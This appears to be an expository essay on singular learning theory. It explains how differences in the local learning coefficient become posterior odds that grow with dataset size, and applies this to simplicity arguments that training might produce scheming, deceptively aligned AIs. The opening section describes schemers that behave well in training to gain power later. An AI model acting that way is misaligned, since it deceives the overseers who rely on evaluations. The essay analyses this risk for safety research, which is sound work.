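# How Differences in the Learning Coefficient Translate into Posterior Odds, and What This Means for Simplicity Arguments about Scheming

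## What do simplicity arguments about scheming claim, and what do they assume about probability?

In writing on AI safety, scheming means that an AI behaves well in training to gain power later, in pursuit of a goal its trainers did not intend. Some authors call this deceptive alignment. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, estimated a roughly 25% chance that standard training methods would produce a schemer if applied to a goal-directed AI sophisticated enough to scheme. A schemer does well on tests to win trust, so good test results are weak evidence that a model is not one. Several writers have therefore tried to work out which kinds of models are likely to come out of training. Some of them argue from simplicity, on the grounds that training tends to find simple solutions and a schemer can have a simpler goal than a well-intentioned model.

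Any such argument needs a rule for turning simplicity into probability. The usual rule comes from the theory of computation and counts bits of program code. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks, leads to a different rule. Under this rule, how much an advantage in simplicity affects probability depends on the amount of data.

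### What training leaves open

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. The training loss is the average penalty for the network's errors on a fixed set of examples. The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), lowers the loss by repeatedly making small changes to the parameters, using a small batch of examples each time. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, points out that a large network has astronomically many parameter settings that fit the training examples perfectly but produce very different outputs on other inputs. Researchers call a training method's tendency to end at some of these settings rather than others its inductive bias.

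*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) describes a classifier trained on blue shapes of one form and red shapes of another, then tested with the colours swapped. Sorting by colour and sorting by form work equally well on the training examples, but in practice the classifier sorts by colour. A schemer and a model with the intended goal would pose the same problem on a larger scale. Both give the answers the trainers want throughout training, so only the inductive bias can determine which one training produces.

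### The argument in steps

Hubinger's talk contains the best-known version of the simplicity argument. In outline:

1. A model can do well in training because it wants what its trainers want. It can also do well because it wants something else and expects good behaviour to pay off later.
2. Nearly any long-term goal can motivate a schemer: gold coins, stamps, paperclips. A model that behaves as intended for its own sake needs a much more specific goal.
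3. With so many goals available, the simplest one that motivates scheming may well be simpler than any goal that makes a model behave as intended, above all if the trainers want something complicated.
4. Training favours simple solutions, so other things being equal it favours schemers.

Hubinger adds that the description of the intended goal gets longer as the trainers' wishes become more complicated, while the description of the simplest long-term goal stays the same length. On this view, the difference in length grows as tasks get harder.

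The argument so far assumes that the models differ only in their goals, which Carlsmith doubts. A schemer also has to work out why behaving well serves its goal and when to stop, and this reasoning may need extra parameters. Hubinger answers that the extra reasoning takes computing time when the model runs but adds nothing to what the parameters must specify. Neither offers a measurement. Carlsmith also points out that if training selects the simplest long-term goal, regardless of the path it takes, then a model trained only to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen, if that were the simplest goal available. He finds this hard to believe, and gives simplicity arguments little weight beyond the other reasons for concern.

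Step 2 is easily confused with a cruder claim, that schemers are likely because there are more of them. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* attacks this reasoning with a parallel case: there are also "more" networks that memorise their training examples and fail on new ones than networks that generalise, so counting would lead us to expect failure, but that is not what has happened in deep learning. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, list simplicity and counting as separate considerations within what they call an implicit prior over motivations. One reader objected in the comments that counting is invalid unless it is grounded in the prior of the neural network itself. That seems right, and the same requirement applies to simplicity. Step 4 has force only if some probability distribution, defended on independent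 grounds, puts more weight on simpler algorithms. Carlsmith warns against defining the simpler hypothesis as the more probable one, which he calls "trivial simplicity". Step 4 would then be true by definition, and step 3 would assume the conclusion.

### How much simpler, and how much more probable?

The argument therefore depends on two separate quantities: how much simpler the schemer's goal is, and how much each unit of simplicity raises a goal's probability. Discussion has mostly concerned the first. Hubinger leaves the size of this gap open, saying that alignment researchers might be "10 bits" or "10,000 bits underwater", and that these would be very different situations. But measuring the gap in bits already assumes something about how simplicity translates into probability.

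Suppose a drawer holds eight fair coins and one two-headed coin, and someone draws a coin at random. The prior, meaning the probability of each hypothesis before any data, is 8/9 for a fair coin and 1/9 for the two-headed one. The odds are the ratio of these probabilities, 8 to 1. Two tosses of the coin both land heads. A fair coin does this with probability 1/4 and the two-headed coin with probability 1, so Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 1/4, which leaves 2 to 1. The posterior, meaning the probability after the data, is 2/3 for a fair coin.

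Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. In base 2, the log-odds start at 3 bits and each of the two heads subtracts one bit, leaving 1 bit. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the log-odds fall from 2.08 to 0.69. One bit is about 0.69 nats.

If we replace the two-headed coin with a fair silver one and only hear the results called out from the next room, both hypotheses give every sequence of heads and tails the same probability. The odds against silver therefore stay at 8 to 1, even after a million tosses.

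### A factor of two per bit

In the coin example, the contents of the drawer fixed the prior. For algorithms, the familiar source is the theory of induction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. If we feed a general-purpose computer random bits, each chosen by a coin toss, the chance of spelling out one particular program of ℓ bits is 2^(−ℓ), because each further bit halves it. The length of the shortest program that specifies something is its Kolmogorov complexity, K. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) sets out a form of Solomonoff's prior that gives each hypothesis the weight 2^(−K).

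This gives the second quantity a definite value. If the simpler of two hypotheses is 10 bits shorter, the prior odds in its favour are 2^10, or 1,024 to 1. A gap of 10,000 bits would make them about 10^3010 to 1, which no realistic evidence could overturn.

What data do to these odds follows from the updating rule, which Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, writes out for a mixture of predictors. After each observation, every hypothesis has its weight multiplied by the probability it gave to that observation, and a common factor then rescales all the weights. The common factor cancels in a ratio. For two hypotheses A and B, then:

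new odds of A to B = old odds × (probability A gave to the observation ÷ probability B gave to it)

If A and B make identical predictions for every observation so far, the fraction in brackets equals 1 each time, as it did for the silver coin. The odds stay at 2^(K(B) − K(A)), where K(A) and K(B) are the complexities of the two hypotheses, regardless of the number of observations. This holds even if A and B would make different predictions on later inputs. When the rule is applied to a schemer and a model with the intended goal, a one-bit advantage in simplicity changes the odds by a factor of two, whether there have been a hundred training examples or a trillion.

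Program length, and so K, depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the choice of universal machine. The lengths that any two machines assign differ by at most a constant, roughly the size of a translator between them. Sterkenburg stresses that this bound is of little help for a particular object, since a suitable choice of machines can make the difference as large as one likes. A 10-bit gap between two goals could vanish or change sign on another machine. Carlsmith similarly finds it unclear when such constants matter to the comparison in the case of scheming.

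Whether neural networks have anything like this prior is partly an empirical matter. Sterkenburg describes work by Mingard and colleagues, who drew the parameters of a fully connected network at random and looked at which true-or-false functions it computed. The probability of a function tracked 2^(−K̃), where K̃ is an estimate of complexity from a standard compression algorithm (the true K is uncomputable). Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but doubts that it has much to do with Solomonoff's prior, since any predictor favours short descriptions under some way of measuring length. Carlsmith has a similar suspicion about the Levin bound, a theorem that people cite to support such findings, but he considers the experiments more substantive. The experiments' main limitation here is that they concern networks with random parameters, before any training, so they leave open whether training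 data change the odds.

### Code length and parameters

There is also some ambiguity in step 4, where simplicity could be a property of the network's algorithm or of how the network's parameters encode it. In *Simplicity arguments*, a section of the same report, Carlsmith separates these two notions, which other writers often blur. "Re-writing simplicity" is measured by the length of the algorithm when rewritten in a language such as Python. This is Hubinger's notion, and it is closely related to K. "Parameter simplicity" depends on how many parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm.

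Carlsmith prefers to work with parameter simplicity because it avoids an arbitrary choice of language and concerns a resource that SGD actually has to manage. An algorithm that uses fewer parameters leaves more of them free for other work, which should improve performance. But the definition of parameter simplicity doesn't specify how much more probable an algorithm becomes for each parameter it saves, whereas the weight 2^(−K) halves with each extra bit of code.

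It is also hard to count the parameters that a network uses. Take a toy network that multiplies its input x by two parameters, a and b. Its output depends only on x and the product a·b, so a = 2 and b = 3 give exactly the same predictions as a = 1 and b = 6. The settings with product 6 form a curve, and a single parameter could produce all the same functions as these two. Something similar happens in real networks. In Levine's example, one column of a weight matrix (a table of parameters) is zero, so the corresponding row of the matrix before it can change freely without affecting the output.

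Models like these, in which some changes to the parameters leave the predictions unchanged, are called singular. The classical formulas of large-sample statistics fail for singular models because they assume a single best parameter setting at the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss. Singular learning theory replaces these formulas. Levine explains that in this theory, a solution is simple when many nearby parameter settings do nearly as well, regardless of how many parameters the network has.

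### From programs to regions

This changes what a hypothesis is. Solomonoff's theory deals with a list of separate programs, each with its own weight. A network's parameters vary continuously, and under a smooth prior any single setting has probability zero. Only regions have positive probability. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, frame the alignment problem in this way. They take one region of parameter space around a "simple but misaligned" solution and another around a "complex but aligned" one, and ask which has the greater posterior mass, meaning the probability that Bayesian updating assigns to a region after n samples. (SGD is not Bayesian updating, so whether trained networks follow such a calculation is a further question.)

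A region's posterior mass is proportional to the prior density times e^(−n × loss), added up over every setting in the region. Few of those settings fit the data exactly as well as the best one. If a setting's loss is worse by 0.01 nats per sample, its weight relative to the best setting falls to 37% of its starting value after 100 samples. After 10,000 samples it falls to about 4 × 10^(−44) of that value, and the setting contributes almost nothing to the region's mass.

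Both regions lose settings in this way as data accumulate, even if the best setting in each fits equally well. They may lose them at different rates, because one solution may have far more settings around it that fit nearly as well. The odds on the silver coin stayed the same because every prediction matched, but the two regions contain slightly different predictors, so their odds can change. The fixed factor of two per bit therefore needs a replacement when the hypotheses are regions of a continuous parameter space.

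## Why does posterior mass shrink as n to the power −λ?

How fast a region of parameter space loses posterior mass depends on the volume of settings that fit nearly as well as its best one, and on how quickly that volume shrinks as the tolerance for "nearly" gets smaller. To get a formula, we can calculate the volume for a given tolerance and then work out which tolerance corresponds to n samples.

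### The volume of nearly-as-good settings

Let w* be a solution, meaning a parameter setting whose population loss is no higher than that of any other setting in a small ball around it. The population loss averages the penalty over the whole distribution that the training examples come from. The training loss changes from one training set to the next, so the setting that looks best on a finite training set is likely to be slightly worse than the true best, as Furman and Lau (2024) point out in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*.

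The excess loss E(w) of a setting w is its population loss minus that of w*. The prior volume V(ε) is the prior probability of drawing a setting that lies in the ball and has E(w) < ε.

With a single parameter and a uniform prior, volume is length, up to a constant. If the solution is at w = 0 and the excess loss is w², the settings with excess loss below ε lie between −√ε and √ε, so V(ε) = 2ε^(1/2). If the excess loss is w⁴ instead, V(ε) = 2ε^(1/4). At ε = 0.0001 the two lengths are 0.02 and 0.2. At ε = 0.00000001 they are 0.0002 and 0.02. Reducing ε by a factor of 10,000 therefore shrinks the first length by a factor of 100 but the second by a factor of only 10.

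Watanabe found the general form of this law, and Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted it to the neighbourhood of a single solution. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ~ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a positive constant, the exponent λ is the solution's local learning coefficient (a positive rational number), and m is its multiplicity (a positive whole number). When m = 1, the logarithm drops out, and halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ. Lau and colleagues describe λ as the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error. When λ is smaller, more of the nearby settings still meet the standard as ε shrinks.

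The logarithm appears when sets of equally good settings cross. For example, if the toy network multiplies its input by a·b and the correct output is always zero, the excess loss is proportional to a²b², which is zero on both axes. Away from the origin, the nearly-as-good settings form a thin strip around each axis, and the strips widen towards the crossing. On the square where a and b run from −1 to 1, the area with a²b² < ε is 4√ε + 2√ε · ln(1/ε). The second term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

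Troiani and Murfet state an equivalent definition that gives both λ and m, using the integral of E(w)^z over the prior as a function of z. For an excess loss of w² on the interval from −1 to 1, with volume as plain length, this integral is 2/(2z + 1), which becomes infinite at z = −1/2. For w⁴ it is 2/(4z + 1), which becomes infinite at z = −1/4. In general, the largest z at which the integral becomes infinite is −λ, and m counts how many times the denominator is zero there. For a²b² the integral is the square of 2/(2z + 1), so the factor 2z + 1 appears twice in the denominator and m = 2.

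Most loss functions are not this simple, and finding λ by hand requires a change of coordinates. Hironaka's 1964 theorem guarantees that suitable coordinates exist. In these coordinates, the excess loss is locally a product of even powers, up to a positive factor, and the volume element is also a product of powers. If a coordinate u appears as u^(2k) in the loss and as u^h in the volume element, it contributes (h + 1)/(2k). The smallest of these values is λ, and m is the number of coordinates that attain it together.

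Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, describes a small neural network with three parameters and excess loss (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. Substituting c = ab(bs − 1), where s is a new coordinate, gives ab + c = ab²s, so the excess loss becomes a²b⁴(1 + s²). A small step in s moves c by ab² times as much, so the volume element gains the factor |ab²|. The coordinate a gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1 and b gives (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4. The other coordinate systems needed to cover the neighbourhood give no smaller value, so λ = 3/4 and m = 1. Three parameters at the bottom of an ordinary bowl would give λ = 3/2.

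Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves λ unchanged. Such a change multiplies small volumes by a factor that stays between fixed limits, so it can alter c but not the exponent.

### How finely n samples separate settings

After n samples, a setting with excess loss E(w) has a weight of about e^(−nE(w)) relative to the best setting in its region, apart from differences in prior density and random variation in the sample. This relative weight is 90% when the excess loss is 0.1/n, 37% at 1/n, and only 0.0045% at 10/n. Settings with excess loss well below the threshold of 1/n therefore have almost the same weight as the best setting, while those well above it contribute almost nothing.

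The threshold is 1/n because an excess loss of 1/n per example adds up to one nat over n training examples, which shifts the odds between two parameter settings by a factor of only about 2.7.

The mass of the region should therefore be close to V(1/n). Substituting ε = 1/n into the volume law gives

mass ≈ c · n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1)

*You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, a post introducing the work of Lau and colleagues, likens the threshold to a sea level that falls as data come in. The comparison between two regions depends on how fast the area below sea level shrinks in each.

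A sharp threshold is only an approximation, since the weights fall off smoothly. The exact calculation sorts settings by their excess loss and adds up e^(−nε) over all values of ε, each counted according to the extra volume it brings in. For V(ε) = c·ε^λ this gives

∫ e^(−nε) · cλε^(λ−1) dε = c · Γ(λ + 1) · n^(−λ)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Smoothing the threshold thus multiplies the estimate by Γ(λ + 1), which can be large when λ is large but is the same for every n.

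### Two minima worked in full

Suppose the loss of a one-parameter model has two minima, equally low and some distance apart, with the same prior density at both. At a distance w from the minimum, the excess loss is w² near one and w⁴ near the other, so the posterior masses around them are proportional to the integrals of e^(−nw²) and e^(−nw⁴). We can integrate over the whole line because the weight has already fallen to e^(−n) at a distance of 1.

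For the quadratic minimum, substitute u = n^(1/2)·w. Then nw² = u² and dw = n^(−1/2) du, so

∫ e^(−nw²) dw = n^(−1/2) ∫ e^(−u²) du = √π · n^(−1/2) ≈ 1.77 n^(−1/2)

For the quartic minimum, substitute u = n^(1/4)·w. Then nw⁴ = u⁴ and dw = n^(−1/4) du, so

∫ e^(−nw⁴) dw = n^(−1/4) ∫ e^(−u⁴) du = 2Γ(5/4) · n^(−1/4) ≈ 1.81 n^(−1/4)

In both cases the integral over u is a fixed number, so all the dependence on n comes from the substitution. The exponents match the volume law, with λ = 1/2 for the quadratic minimum and λ = 1/4 for the quartic one. The rough estimate V(1/n) gives 2n^(−1/2) and 2n^(−1/4), which have the right powers of n but slightly wrong constants.

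| n | Mass near the quadratic minimum | Mass near the quartic minimum | Odds for the quartic (flatter) minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.177 | 0.573 | 3.2 |
| 10^4 | 0.0177 | 0.181 | 10 |
| 10^6 | 0.00177 | 0.0573 | 32 |
| 10^8 | 0.000177 | 0.0181 | 102 |

The odds in favour of the quartic minimum are 1.02 · n^(1/4). They grow without limit, but slowly, since raising them tenfold takes ten thousand times as much data. The odds on the silver coin stayed fixed because the fit was equal, but here they change because additional data rules out parameters near the quadratic minimum faster than those near the quartic one.

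### The free energy formula

Researchers usually state the result in logarithms. The free energy of a region, a term from physics, is minus the logarithm of its unnormalised posterior mass, so a region with lower free energy has more mass. For a region around a solution w*,

F = n·L + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + constant

where L is the training loss per sample at w* and the logarithms are natural. Watanabe states the theorem for the parameter space as a whole, and Lau and colleagues derive the version for a ball around one solution. The loss has to be the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct output. Lau and colleagues note that this includes the two most common choices, cross-entropy and mean squared error.

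The term n·L measures fit as the total loss of w* over the training set, and e^(−nL) is the probability that w* gives to the training data. Because n·L grows in proportion to n, even a small difference in loss between two solutions will eventually outweigh the other terms in the formula if it persists as n increases.

The λ log n term accounts for the neighbours that drop out as n grows, and e^(−λ log n) equals n^(−λ). The log log n term accounts for crossings. Its sign is negative, so a higher multiplicity m increases the mass, which is multiplied by (log n)^(m−1). With m = 2, this factor is about 9 at n = 10^4 and 28 at n = 10^12.

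The constant includes everything that does not grow with n, such as c, the prior density near the solution, and the effect of the particular training set. The training set's effect is random, but its distribution becomes fixed as n grows. For moderate n, the constant can be large enough to be decisive.

Watanabe (2024) notes in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* that e^(−F) for a region is proportional to the region's posterior probability. The odds of region A to region B are therefore e^(F(B) − F(A)). If the two regions have the same training loss and the same multiplicity, the terms in L and log log n cancel, leaving a fixed factor times n^(λ(B) − λ(A)). For the two minima above, the odds are 1.02 times n^(1/4). Among equally good solutions within one model, Bayesian updating favours the one with the smaller λ. *Patterning*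 (2026) uses Watanabe's name for this preference, "internal model selection".

### Regular models and what lowers λ

In a regular model, different parameter settings always give different predictions, and the loss curves upwards in every direction from its minimum. With d parameters and suitable axes, the excess loss near the minimum is approximately a sum of d terms of the form c·w², each with its own curvature c. The weight e^(−nE(w)) is then a product of d factors, one per parameter. Each factor integrates to √(π/(nc)), like the quadratic one above, so the mass is proportional to n^(−d/2). This gives λ = d/2 and m = 1.

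Levine gives a geometric explanation. The posterior concentrates in a ball whose radius is of order n^(−1/2), and whose volume in d dimensions is therefore of order n^(−d/2). With λ = d/2, the two leading terms of the free energy become n·L + (d/2) log n. This is the Bayesian information criterion, which Gideon Schwarz introduced in 1978 and statisticians use to choose between models with different numbers of parameters.

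Within a single regular model, though, the criterion does not distinguish two equally good minima, since both have λ = d/2. Their curvature can still differ, and if one has 100 times the curvature of the other in one direction, it has a tenth of the mass at every n. In a singular model such as a neural network, λ itself can differ between solutions.

The simplest cause of such a difference is an unused parameter. If changing a parameter has no effect on the loss, the integral over it equals the prior probability of the range it can move over, with no factor of n^(−1/2). Each unused parameter therefore lowers λ by 1/2. If the loss around a solution is bowl-shaped in 700 of a network's 1,000 parameters and doesn't depend on the other 300, the solution has λ = 350 instead of 500.

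A parameter can also affect the loss only weakly near the solution. If the excess loss grows as w⁴, the parameter contributes 1/4 to λ, and if it grows as w^(2k), it contributes 1/(2k). Watanabe gives rules for combining parts of the excess loss that depend on separate parameters. If the parts are added, their λ values add, so a² + b² has λ = 1. If they are multiplied, λ is the smallest of their values, so a²b⁴ has λ = 1/4.

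These rules also show why the curvature of the loss is a poor substitute for λ. Both a⁴ + b⁴ and a²b⁴ have zero curvature in every direction at the origin, but λ is 1/2 for the first and 1/4 for the second. A volume estimate based on curvature alone would be infinite for both. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* attributes this failure to the many flat directions in real networks.

### Conditions for the formula

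The standard theorem assumes that the training samples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards, and its experience changes as its behaviour changes. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar formula for this setting, in which the samples are still independent but can come from different distributions. Regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward, replaces the loss.

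The loss must also be analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near every setting. Smoothness is not enough. For example, an excess loss of e^(−1/w²) is smooth, but the settings where it is below ε span a length of 2/√(ln(1/ε)), which shrinks more slowly than any positive power of ε, so there is no positive λ. Networks built from the popular ReLU units, whose response has a kink at zero, do not strictly meet the condition. Lau and colleagues stress that the usual conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that many results still hold when some of them fail.

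The prior density has to be positive at the solution, and its exact value then affects only the constant factor. A prior that is zero there changes the exponent. For example, if the excess loss is w², a prior density proportional to |w| makes the mass proportional to 1/n, so λ rises from 1/2 to 1. This matters in practice for Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice for statisticians who want to avoid favouring any setting. Watanabe points out that Jeffreys' prior is zero at singularities and gives a singular model a λ of at least d/2.

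The formula describes the limit of large n, and convergence can be slow. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) reports logarithmically slow convergence in a toy model with multiplicity 2. The area calculation for a²b² shows how this happens. The exact area exceeds its leading term by 22% at ε = 10^(−4) and still by 11% at 10^(−8).

A less obvious condition, which singular learning theory calls relatively finite variance, limits the random variation in the training loss. The average squared difference between a setting's loss and the best setting's loss on a single sample must be at most a fixed multiple of the average difference. For settings with excess loss near 1/n, the random variation then adds up to a few nats over the whole training set, regardless of n, so the constant term can absorb it.

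The condition also implies that all the best settings in a region make the same predictions. Otherwise two settings could have equal population loss but do better on different samples, and their total training losses would then differ by an amount of order √n. At n = 10^6, that difference is on the order of 1,000 nats, while log n is about 14. The condition holds automatically if some setting reproduces the data distribution exactly, or if the model is regular. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the condition is for real data.

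At a local minimum that is not the lowest in the whole parameter space, no nearby setting reproduces the data distribution, so Lau and colleagues must also assume relatively finite variance within the ball. They also require that no equally good setting in the ball has a smaller λ than w* itself. For example, suppose the excess loss is a²b⁴ and the ball is centred on the point a = 0, b = 0.5. Near that point the loss behaves like a², which suggests λ = 1/2. But if the ball is large enough to reach the line b = 0, it also contains equally good settings near which the loss behaves like b⁴. These settings account for most of the ball's posterior mass when n is large, so the correct exponent is 1/4.

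### The same network on different data

In a regular model, λ is d/2 whatever the data. In a singular model, λ also depends on the data distribution. For example, a network with one parameter w might multiply its input by w². If the correct multiplier is 4, the excess loss is proportional to (w² − 4)², which is about 16(w − 2)² near w = 2, so λ = 1/2. If the correct multiplier is 0, the excess loss is proportional to w⁴, so λ = 1/4. The same network can therefore produce either of the integrals worked out above, depending on the correct multiplier.

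Watanabe concludes that we cannot look up λ for a given network, because the true distribution is unknown. Researchers who work with trained networks have to estimate λ by sampling.

λ also depends on the distribution of inputs. Suppose a network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two inputs that vary independently. Both parameters affect the loss, and λ = 1. If x₂ is zero in every example that the training distribution can produce, w₂ becomes an unused parameter and λ falls to 1/2. In general, a parameter that affects the output only on inputs that never occur in training adds nothing to λ, however large its effect on those inputs.

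## What is a difference in λ worth in bits, and why does its worth grow with the dataset?

For two solutions with the same training loss and the same multiplicity, the free energy formula puts the odds in favour of the simpler one at a fixed factor times n^Δλ, where Δλ is the λ of the more complex solution minus that of the simpler one. In nats, this becomes

log-odds = Δλ · ln n + constant

At equal loss, then, each unit of Δλ is worth ln n nats, or log2 n bits. This is the conversion rate.

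*Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2026) studies a case in which the losses match exactly. The hypotheses are codes for Turing machines, and each symbol of the code can be slightly uncertain, so the codes form a continuous space. Two machines that give the right output on every input have the same loss on every dataset, yet as n grows, the odds increasingly favour the neighbourhood of the machine with the smaller λ, because slightly noisy copies of that machine go wrong less often. Murfet and Troiani add that the lower-order terms may matter a good deal for programs, and they call λ a starting point for the theory.

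### The conversion rate

The table gives the rate for four dataset sizes and the resulting odds for two values of Δλ, leaving out the constant.

| n | Nats per unit of Δλ | Bits per unit of Δλ | Odds at Δλ = 1/2 | Odds at Δλ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 9.2 | 13.3 | 100 | 10^20 |
| 10^6 | 13.8 | 19.9 | 1,000 | 10^30 |
| 10^9 | 20.7 | 29.9 | about 31,600 | 10^45 |
| 10^12 | 27.6 | 39.9 | 1,000,000 | 10^60 |

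Doubling n raises log2 n by one, so it adds Δλ bits to the log-odds, whether n goes from 100 to 200 or from one trillion to two trillion. Squaring n doubles the log-odds and therefore squares the odds. At Δλ = 1/2, going from 10^6 to 10^12 samples raises the odds from 1,000 to 1 to 1,000,000 to 1.

The rate grows slowly with the dataset. It is only three times as high at a trillion samples as at ten thousand, although the dataset is a hundred million times as large. One more sample adds about Δλ/n nats to the log odds, which is 0.000005 nats for Δλ = 5 and a million samples.

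Under Solomonoff's prior, a program 10 bits shorter than another has odds of 1,024 to 1 in its favour at every n. In a network, one extra unused parameter lowers λ by 1/2, which is worth 6.6 bits at n = 10^4, about 10 bits at 10^6 and about 20 bits at 10^12. We therefore can't compare an advantage in code length with an advantage in λ until we know how much data there is. Under this rule, the answer to Hubinger's question of whether alignment researchers are 10 or 10,000 bits underwater would change with n.

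### Precision costs bits

The growth has a simple explanation in terms of precision. Picking out a set of settings with prior probability V takes log2(1/V) bits. A set with probability 1/8 takes three, for instance, because three coin tosses single out one outcome in eight. When m = 1, the volume law then says that describing a solution well enough to stay within an excess loss of ε takes about

λ · log2(1/ε) + constant

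bits. Halving the tolerated loss costs λ further bits.

The two one-parameter minima from earlier have excess losses w² and w⁴ on the interval from −1 to 1. At ε = 2^(−20), about one in a million, the nearly-as-good settings fill 2^(−10) of the interval in the quadratic case and 2^(−5) in the quartic case. Describing a good enough setting therefore takes 10 bits for the quadratic minimum and 5 for the quartic one. At ε = 2^(−40), it takes 20 bits and 10 bits. The gap grows from 5 bits to 10, as Δλ = 1/4 predicts for ε = 1/n.

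Each of these bits still changes the probability by a factor of two, as in Solomonoff's prior. The odds grow because each time the tolerance shrinks, the more complex solution needs more additional bits than the simpler one.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau et al., 2025) makes the same comparison for models with two parameters. A bowl-shaped loss has λ = 1. A valley, in which one parameter has no effect, has λ = 1/2, and a third, more degenerate example has λ = 1/4. Ignoring constants, specifying parameters that achieve a loss within 2^(−8) of the minimum takes about 8 bits in the bowl, 4 in the valley and 2 in the third example.

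The best tolerance gets finer as the dataset grows, because a small error per sample adds up. If we describe a setting only to within ε, encoding the n samples can take up to nε extra nats, and the description itself takes about λ ln(1/ε). The total is smallest at ε = λ/n. For n = 10^6 and λ = 10, the best tolerance is 0.00001 and the total is about 125 nats. The total would be 1,069 nats with a tolerance a hundred times coarser, and 161 with one a hundred times finer.

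Urdshals and colleagues give a further reason not to use a precision finer than about 1/n. Because the sample is random, even the distribution that fits it best is typically off by order 1/n. Extra digits would therefore lengthen the description without shortening the encoded data.

Daniel Murfet, one of the mathematicians who developed the local learning coefficient, has put this in terms of Kolmogorov complexity. Start from a parameter setting θ_0 with excess loss below ε, and suppose that we want a setting θ_near with excess loss below some smaller η. We can get there by halving the tolerance again and again, which takes log2(ε/η) steps. Each step costs about λ bits if we ignore the multiplicity. This suggests the bound

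K(θ_near | θ_0) ≤ λ · log2(ε/η)

where the left-hand side is the length of the shortest program that produces θ_near when given θ_0. With λ = 10, refining from ε = 0.01 to η = 10^(−8) takes about 199 bits. The cost of finding θ_0 in the first place is not included. It doesn't depend on η, so in the free energy it would belong to the constant term. In practice η can't be smaller than the computer's number format allows, which eventually limits the growth.

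### A code of length λ log n

Urdshals and colleagues turn this reading into a theorem about sending data. A sender wants to transmit n samples to a receiver who knows the network's architecture but not its parameters. In a two-part code, the sender first describes one distribution p that the network can represent, then sends the data in a code designed for p. That code gives a sample x a message of length −log p(x), so likelier samples get shorter messages. The redundancy R_n is the total message length minus the length the data would need if both sides knew the true distribution.

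The theorem says that there is a two-part code with

R_n = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

where O(1) stands for a random term whose size does not grow with n. These are the same terms that the free energy has beyond n·L.

The construction works as follows:

1. For a tolerance ε, the sender and receiver agree on a finite list of distributions, chosen so that everything the network can represent lies within ε of some entry. They measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra nats per sample that one pays for using the wrong distribution.
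2. Each entry gets a codeword whose length is the logarithm of the whole parameter volume divided by the volume of settings within about ε of that entry. If many parameter settings produce nearly the same distribution, its codeword is short.
3. The sender finds the distribution that fits the data best, rounds it to the nearest entry, and transmits the codeword and then the data.
4. The tolerance is a/n for some constant a. The encoded data then exceed the ideal length by an amount that does not grow with n, so all the growth is in the codeword. The volume law gives its length as λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, up to a constant.

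In a regular model, λ = d/2 and each of the d parameters takes ½ log2 n bits. With a million samples, that is about 10 bits per parameter, enough to specify its value to within roughly a thousandth of its range. A singular model can use fewer bits because some parameters, or combinations of them, need little or no precision.

The theorem assumes that the network can represent the true distribution exactly, that there are finitely many possible samples, each with a probability above a fixed minimum, and that the samples are drawn independently. Urdshals and colleagues call the independence assumption a severe weakness when the data is language. They suggest treating each chunk of text that fills the context window as one independent data point during a language model's initial training. They say their framework does not yet explain what a model gains from later fine-tuning and reinforcement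 learning.

They also derive a less formal rule for rounding a trained network's d parameters, which they test on the Pythia language models. At a loss tolerance of ε, each parameter should need about (λ/d) log2(1/ε) bits. This rule accounts for volume but not shape. In the two-parameter valley, the predicted total is enough if every bit goes to the parameter that matters. Ordinary rounding, which gives both parameters the same number of bits, would need twice as many.

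### Murfet and Bushnaq on Kolmogorov complexity

The codeword lengths come from parameter volume, which isn't obviously related to the length of a computer program. Murfet and the researcher Lucius Bushnaq argued about this in 2025.

Bushnaq had set out his basic idea in *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction*. He started with all programs N bits long, each equally probable. If a hypothesis needs only K bits of code, the other N − K bits can be anything, so 2^(N−K) of the 2^N programs implement it. Its share of the total is 2^(−K), even though the prior has no built-in preference for short programs. Bushnaq then sketched a proof that Bayesian learning on a transformer or recurrent network, run in a loop on its own output, is a form of Solomonoff induction with limited computing time and memory. He wrote that λ would be "sort of" related to Kolmogorov complexity in that setting.

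Murfet objected that K enters Solomonoff's theory through the choice of prior. For any countable list of hypotheses and any prior weights on them, the total excess prediction error of the Bayesian mixture is at most log(1/w), where w is the weight of the true hypothesis. This bound equals K bits only because Solomonoff's theory chooses w = 2^(−K).

With a continuous parameter, the error bound has no such ceiling and grows with log n. The coefficient of log n is λ, which in a singular model depends on the truth, while the prior density affects only the constant term. Murfet saw no clear reason to care more about a constant term containing K than about the term that grows. He concluded that K is central to Solomonoff's theory because the theory uses a countable class of hypotheses. Rounding the parameters would make the class countable again, but he thought K would still be absent unless someone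 explicitly put it into the prior.

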